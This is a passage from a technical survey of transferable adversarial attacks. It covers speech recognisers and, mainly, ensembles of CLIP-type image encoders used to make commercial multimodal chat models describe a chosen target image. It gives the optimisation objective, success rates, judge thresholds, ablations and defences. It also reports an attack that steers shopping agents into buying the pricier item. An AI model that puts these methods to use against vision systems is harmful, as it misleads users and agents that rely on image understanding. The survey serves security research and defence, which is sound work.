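Longer transcripts are harder to transfer. If each number transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer $0.42^4 \approx 3\%$ of the time, close to the measured 4%. At the same rate, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. *TransferBreaker* (2026) points out that an untargeted attacker can evade moderation or keyword search just by making transcripts unreliable, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific and often lengthy output.

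Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognisers to stay resistant because accurate transcription depends on large vocabularies and long sequences. Another survey, *SoK* (2021), attributes poor transfer more to the attacks and suggests that earlier examples had overfitted DeepSpeech. It cites the CommanderSong attack, which added random noise during optimisation and transferred from a recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit to the commercial service iFlytek.

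Later work found an exception among large recognisers that use self-supervised learning, meaning they first learn from recordings without transcripts. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that chosen transcripts do transfer between these models. A related paper, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), gets much better transfer by keeping the perturbation limit fixed instead of shrinking it after each success. Randomly switching off parts of the surrogate during the attack also greatly improves transfer, as it does with image classifiers.

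Other researchers have modified the surrogate or the perturbation. *TransAudio* (2023) adds an optimisation term to a targeted transfer attack to improve the surrogate. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) aligns perturbations with low-level sound features from general speech models and reports better transfer to two commercial recognisers and one open-source model.

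## Ensembles of image encoders against commercial multimodal models

A multimodal chat model such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 writes about images in free text and has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker cannot raise the score of a chosen label. Researchers instead alter a photograph until an ensemble of public image encoders represents it much like a second, unrelated photograph. The attack succeeds if the chat model then describes the subject of the second photograph.

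### Aiming at a picture instead of a label

In most multimodal models, an image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, which a language model processes along with the user's question. Many of these models use an encoder such as CLIP, according to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, and gives similar vectors to images with similar content.

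The attacker picks a target image $x_{\text{tar}}$, such as a photograph of a ship, and looks for an altered image $x^*$ within the perturbation budget that maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(f_k(x^*),\, f_k(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the feature vector that surrogate encoder $k$ computes for image $x$.

Averaging these cosines resembles averaging the losses of several classifiers. If $\theta$ is the angle between the feature vectors of the two images, the gradient of the cosine with respect to the features has length

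$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert f_k(x^*)\rVert}$$

For feature vectors of equal length, an encoder with a cosine similarity of 0.2 therefore has about 2.2 times as much influence as one with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The encoders whose features for the altered image are least similar to the target's tend to have the most influence, which suits a targeted attack.

### A judge in place of a label list

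Three papers from 2026 measure success in nearly the same way. The victim model describes both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Under its instructions, a score of 0.2 or less means the subjects are unrelated, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 1 means the descriptions are nearly identical in meaning. An attack usually counts as successful if it scores about 0.5 or higher.

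This standard is looser than the exact match required in tests on ImageNet classifiers and closer to the test on Clarifai. The score compares the description only with the target, so an image that makes the victim model describe something other than the original or the target counts as a failure. These success rates therefore do not measure the gap between targeted and untargeted transfer on chat models.

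The judge can also count an attack as successful by chance. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested four older attacks on twelve models. These attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on eleven of the models, but 9% to 16% of the time on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Perhaps Gemma describes images in such general terms that some descriptions match even when the attack has failed. The best attack in the study scored 28.0% on Gemma, and some of those successes may also be due to chance.

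### Twelve CLIP encoders against the models of 2024

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and colleagues attacked 12 CLIP encoders at once and tested the resulting images on six commercial and three open models. They used five kinds of target, and used GPT to judge whether each model's description of an image mentioned the target. The table gives the percentage of images judged to meet this test.

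| Target | GPT-4o, limit 8/255 | GPT-4o, limit 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58 | 99 | 91 | 92 |
| Bird | 56 | 97 | 80 | 83 |
| Ship | 57 | 91 | 79 | 82 |
| Deer | 40 | 89 | 74 | 82 |
| Car | 22 | 52 | 42 | 50 |

Liu and colleagues summarise their results as a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o. This is true of cats, birds and ships at the larger limit, but the average over the five targets is 86% at that limit and 47% at 8/255. On a stricter measure, which rejects an image if GPT rates it as badly distorted, success at 8/255 was a little over 30% for most targets. The success rate still rose with the logarithm of the number of encoders, as it had on classifiers.

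Cars were the hardest target for all nine victims, so the cause is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one victim. At the larger limit, attacks aimed at cars succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% for cats. But when the same researchers used ordinary classifiers as surrogates and victims, "car" transferred about as well as "ship". The difficulty therefore probably lies in the way CLIP encoders represent cars or in the target images used.

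### Results on the models of 2026

The three 2026 papers use a harder task. Each paper takes 1,000 photographs and pairs every one with a random photograph from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so the attacker can't concentrate on a few easy subjects. The perturbation limit is 16/255.

Yuan and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. Their attack succeeded on 44.5% of images against GPT-5.4, 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. Turning on these models' step-by-step reasoning changed the rates by less than three percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before it starts to reason, so more reasoning cannot recover the original content.

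*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used five surrogates, adding DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model, to the same three CLIP encoders. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of images against GPT-4o but only 60.8% against GPT-5.4. Newer models were not always harder to fool, as the rate rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

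Jia and colleagues used the same five surrogates. Their attack had an average success rate of 75.0% across six commercial models, including 67.2% on GPT-5.4 and 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, they tested it on five newer models, alongside two attacks by other groups. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
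| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Average | 41.7 | 45.2 | 66.7 |

The average of 66.7% gives OpenAI's models three-fifths of the weight. If each company counted equally, the average would be 71.9%. The choice of attack mattered most on the GPT-5.6 models, where the new attack roughly doubled the rates of the earlier attacks. On Claude Opus 5, all three attacks worked on at least two-thirds of the images.

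These rates are far above the 18% that an ensemble achieved on Google Cloud Vision in 2020, but the scoring, the victim models and the surrogates all differ. The rates also depend on a fairly large perturbation. Averaged over three commercial models, the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded 60.0% of the time at a limit of 16/255, 28.3% at 8/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

The similarity between the original image and the target seems to have little effect on whether an attack on these models succeeds, unlike with classifiers. Jia and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between the two unaltered photographs in each pair. Across the six commercial models in their main test, it averaged 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failures. The pairs were random and mostly unrelated, however, so this comparison includes few easy targets.

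### How the threshold changes the figures

A success rate on a chat model means little without the score that counts as success. Yuan and colleagues report their attack at four thresholds (success rates in per cent):

| Victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |

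The images and descriptions are the same in every column. Depending on the threshold, a paper could report that the attack works on GPT-5.4 three times in four or about one time in 26. The threshold of 0.3 is too low to be useful, because the judge's instructions assign scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme. At that threshold, even the four older attacks count as successful on 54% to 68% of images against Gemma.

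A small change near the usual threshold also has a large effect on the success rate. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cut success on GPT-5.4 from 60.8% to 40.8%, so about a third of the successes had scored between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.8, where the descriptions must be highly related, the rate was 17.7%. GPT-4o was still much easier to fool, with a success rate of 54.3% at 0.8.

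Yuan and colleagues also counted keywords. They took up to three main nouns from the description of each target image and checked for them, or close synonyms, in the description of the altered image. Across 100 images, GPT-5.4's descriptions included at least one keyword in 73% of cases, most of the keywords in 52% and all in 20%. These figures fit the judge's scores. The attack often conveys the main subject but much less often the whole scene.

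### What the newer attacks add to the ensemble

All three papers match more than one summary vector per encoder. A CLIP-type encoder divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. Jia and colleagues group the patches of each image into ten clusters and pair the clusters so that the total difference between them is small, giving less weight to clusters without a good counterpart. They also vary the brightness and colour balance of the altered image during the attack so that the perturbation can't depend on one exact rendering.

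They then removed one part of the attack at a time and tested each version on 100 images against six commercial models:

| Version of the attack | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5 |
| Clusters without a good counterpart count in full | 81.2 |
| Equal weights for the encoders | 80.0 |
| No matching of image parts | 69.2 |
| No changes of brightness and colour | 67.5 |

Giving the encoders equal weights reduces the attack's performance by only 5.5 percentage points, and the particular weighting rule may not explain even that difference, since random weights gave 81.7%, slightly better than equal ones. The full attack mildly favours encoders on which similarity to the target has risen most since the previous evaluation. If one encoder's score rises by 10% and another's falls by 10%, the first gets just 1.22 times the weight of the second. Yuan and colleagues instead favour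 encoders on which the attack is progressing more slowly. Both attacks work well, so the direction of this adjustment does not seem critical.

Intermediate layers matter more. Wang, Ma and colleagues choose the layers whose gradients agree best with the gradient of the whole ensemble. Removing this step lowered the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36% on 100 images, and the average over five models from 81.4% to 62.8%. This agrees with what Inkawhich and colleagues found on classifiers.

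An ensemble achieves almost nothing without a suitable attack. Jia and colleagues ran Chain of Attack, a 2025 attack that normally uses one surrogate, with the same five surrogates. It succeeded on an average of 0.1% of images against the six commercial models.

### Do the victims resemble the surrogates?

Transfer may be easier here because the victims resemble the surrogates. A commercial model may contain a CLIP-type encoder or have learned from many of the same web images and captions. The companies do not disclose enough about their encoders for us to check this directly, but we can compare attacks that use different sets of surrogates.

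If the resemblance were very close, a single CLIP encoder might be enough. Yuan and colleagues tested this by replacing their three encoders with one, ViT-B/16, which has the smaller of the two patch sizes in the basic CLIP design. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the same attack on three encoders.

| Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
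| One CLIP encoder | 6 | 23 | 14 |
| Three CLIP encoders | 43 | 82 | 55 |

The attack success rate roughly quadrupled on Claude and Gemini and rose sevenfold on GPT-5.4. All three surrogates are CLIP encoders, so the improvement did not require a different kind of model. Similarly, ensembles of ResNets transferred much better than one ResNet, even to victim models with other architectures.

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, found a similar jump in a different task. They altered product photographs so that a shopping agent told to buy the cheaper of two items would choose the more expensive one. They tested 200 scenarios with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With the multimodal model Qwen-VL as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded 13% of the time on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a second surrogate, LLaVA-1.6, raised these rates to 41%,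 39% and 35%. Without an attack, the agents chose the wrong item only 2% of the time.

This task is easier than steering a free-form description because the screen shows only two items, so any wrong choice is the one the attacker wants. The test also assumes that the attacker knows the screen layout, and it covers a single decision rather than a complete purchase.

Neither comparison shows whether the ensemble works because it combines several encoders or because one added member happens to resemble the victim. Yuan and colleagues report results for only one of their three encoders alone, and Qian and Kang for only one of their two models. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test every surrogate alone and count the images for which at least one surrogate produces a successful attack. The 2017 results allowed this check for classifiers, and the ensemble clearly did better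 than its members used separately.

Comparing the 2026 papers gives some idea of what different kinds of encoder add. Both Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues ran three older attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first group used three CLIP encoders, and the second added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B. The success rates, in per cent, are nearly the same:

| Attack | GPT-5.4, three surrogates | GPT-5.4, five | Sonnet 4.6, three | Sonnet 4.6, five |
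|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4 | 21.9 | 42.1 | 42.5 |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3 | 29.6 | 49.2 | 47.4 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 62.9 | 63.0 |

The two groups used different random pairs of images and slightly different prompts, which could hide small effects. Still, adding two surrogates of other kinds seems to have helped these attacks little. This may be because the victims have most in common with CLIP-type encoders, or because these attacks, designed around CLIP, make poor use of the other two models.

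Results on open models, whose encoders are public, suggest that resemblance between encoders does not fully explain how well attacks transfer. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL both use encoders from the SigLIP family, which learn from images and captions much as CLIP does. Yet the attack by Yuan and colleagues succeeded on 28.0% of images against Gemma 3 27B and on 80.6% and 77.6% against two sizes of Qwen3-VL. How the developers trained the rest of the model, how it processes images and how it phrases descriptions could also matter.

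*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reached easy targets on small classifiers with a single CLIP surrogate, so an ensemble is not always necessary. Attacking an ensemble also does not guarantee transfer. In 2024, researchers optimised images against ensembles of complete vision-language models and found that the images rarely worked on models outside the ensemble.

### Filters and robust encoders

A provider could defend against these attacks by processing each image before passing it to the model. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences with 100 images and six commercial models. Their attack's average success rate was 85.5% without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression and 60.5% after a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The best defence was DISCO, a trained network that cleans the image, but the attack still succeeded 58.7% of the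 time.

The attack by Yuan and colleagues was more fragile. Slight Gaussian smoothing reduced its success to 3% on GPT-5.4, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, although cropping the image's edges did not help. Smoothing may stop some attacks, but it also removes detail that the model needs for other tasks, such as reading small text. Neither group adapted its attack to the defence, and an attacker who expected smoothing might do better.

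Another option is to make the encoder more robust, as in Robust-CLIP, a CLIP encoder trained further on adversarial images. Qian and Kang found that robust encoders only partly reduced the success rate of their attack on shopping agents, which was about 80% when the attacker had full access to the model. Combining robust encoders with a procedure called Verify-then-Act brought the success rate below 10%, but the agents also made more mistakes on unaltered images.
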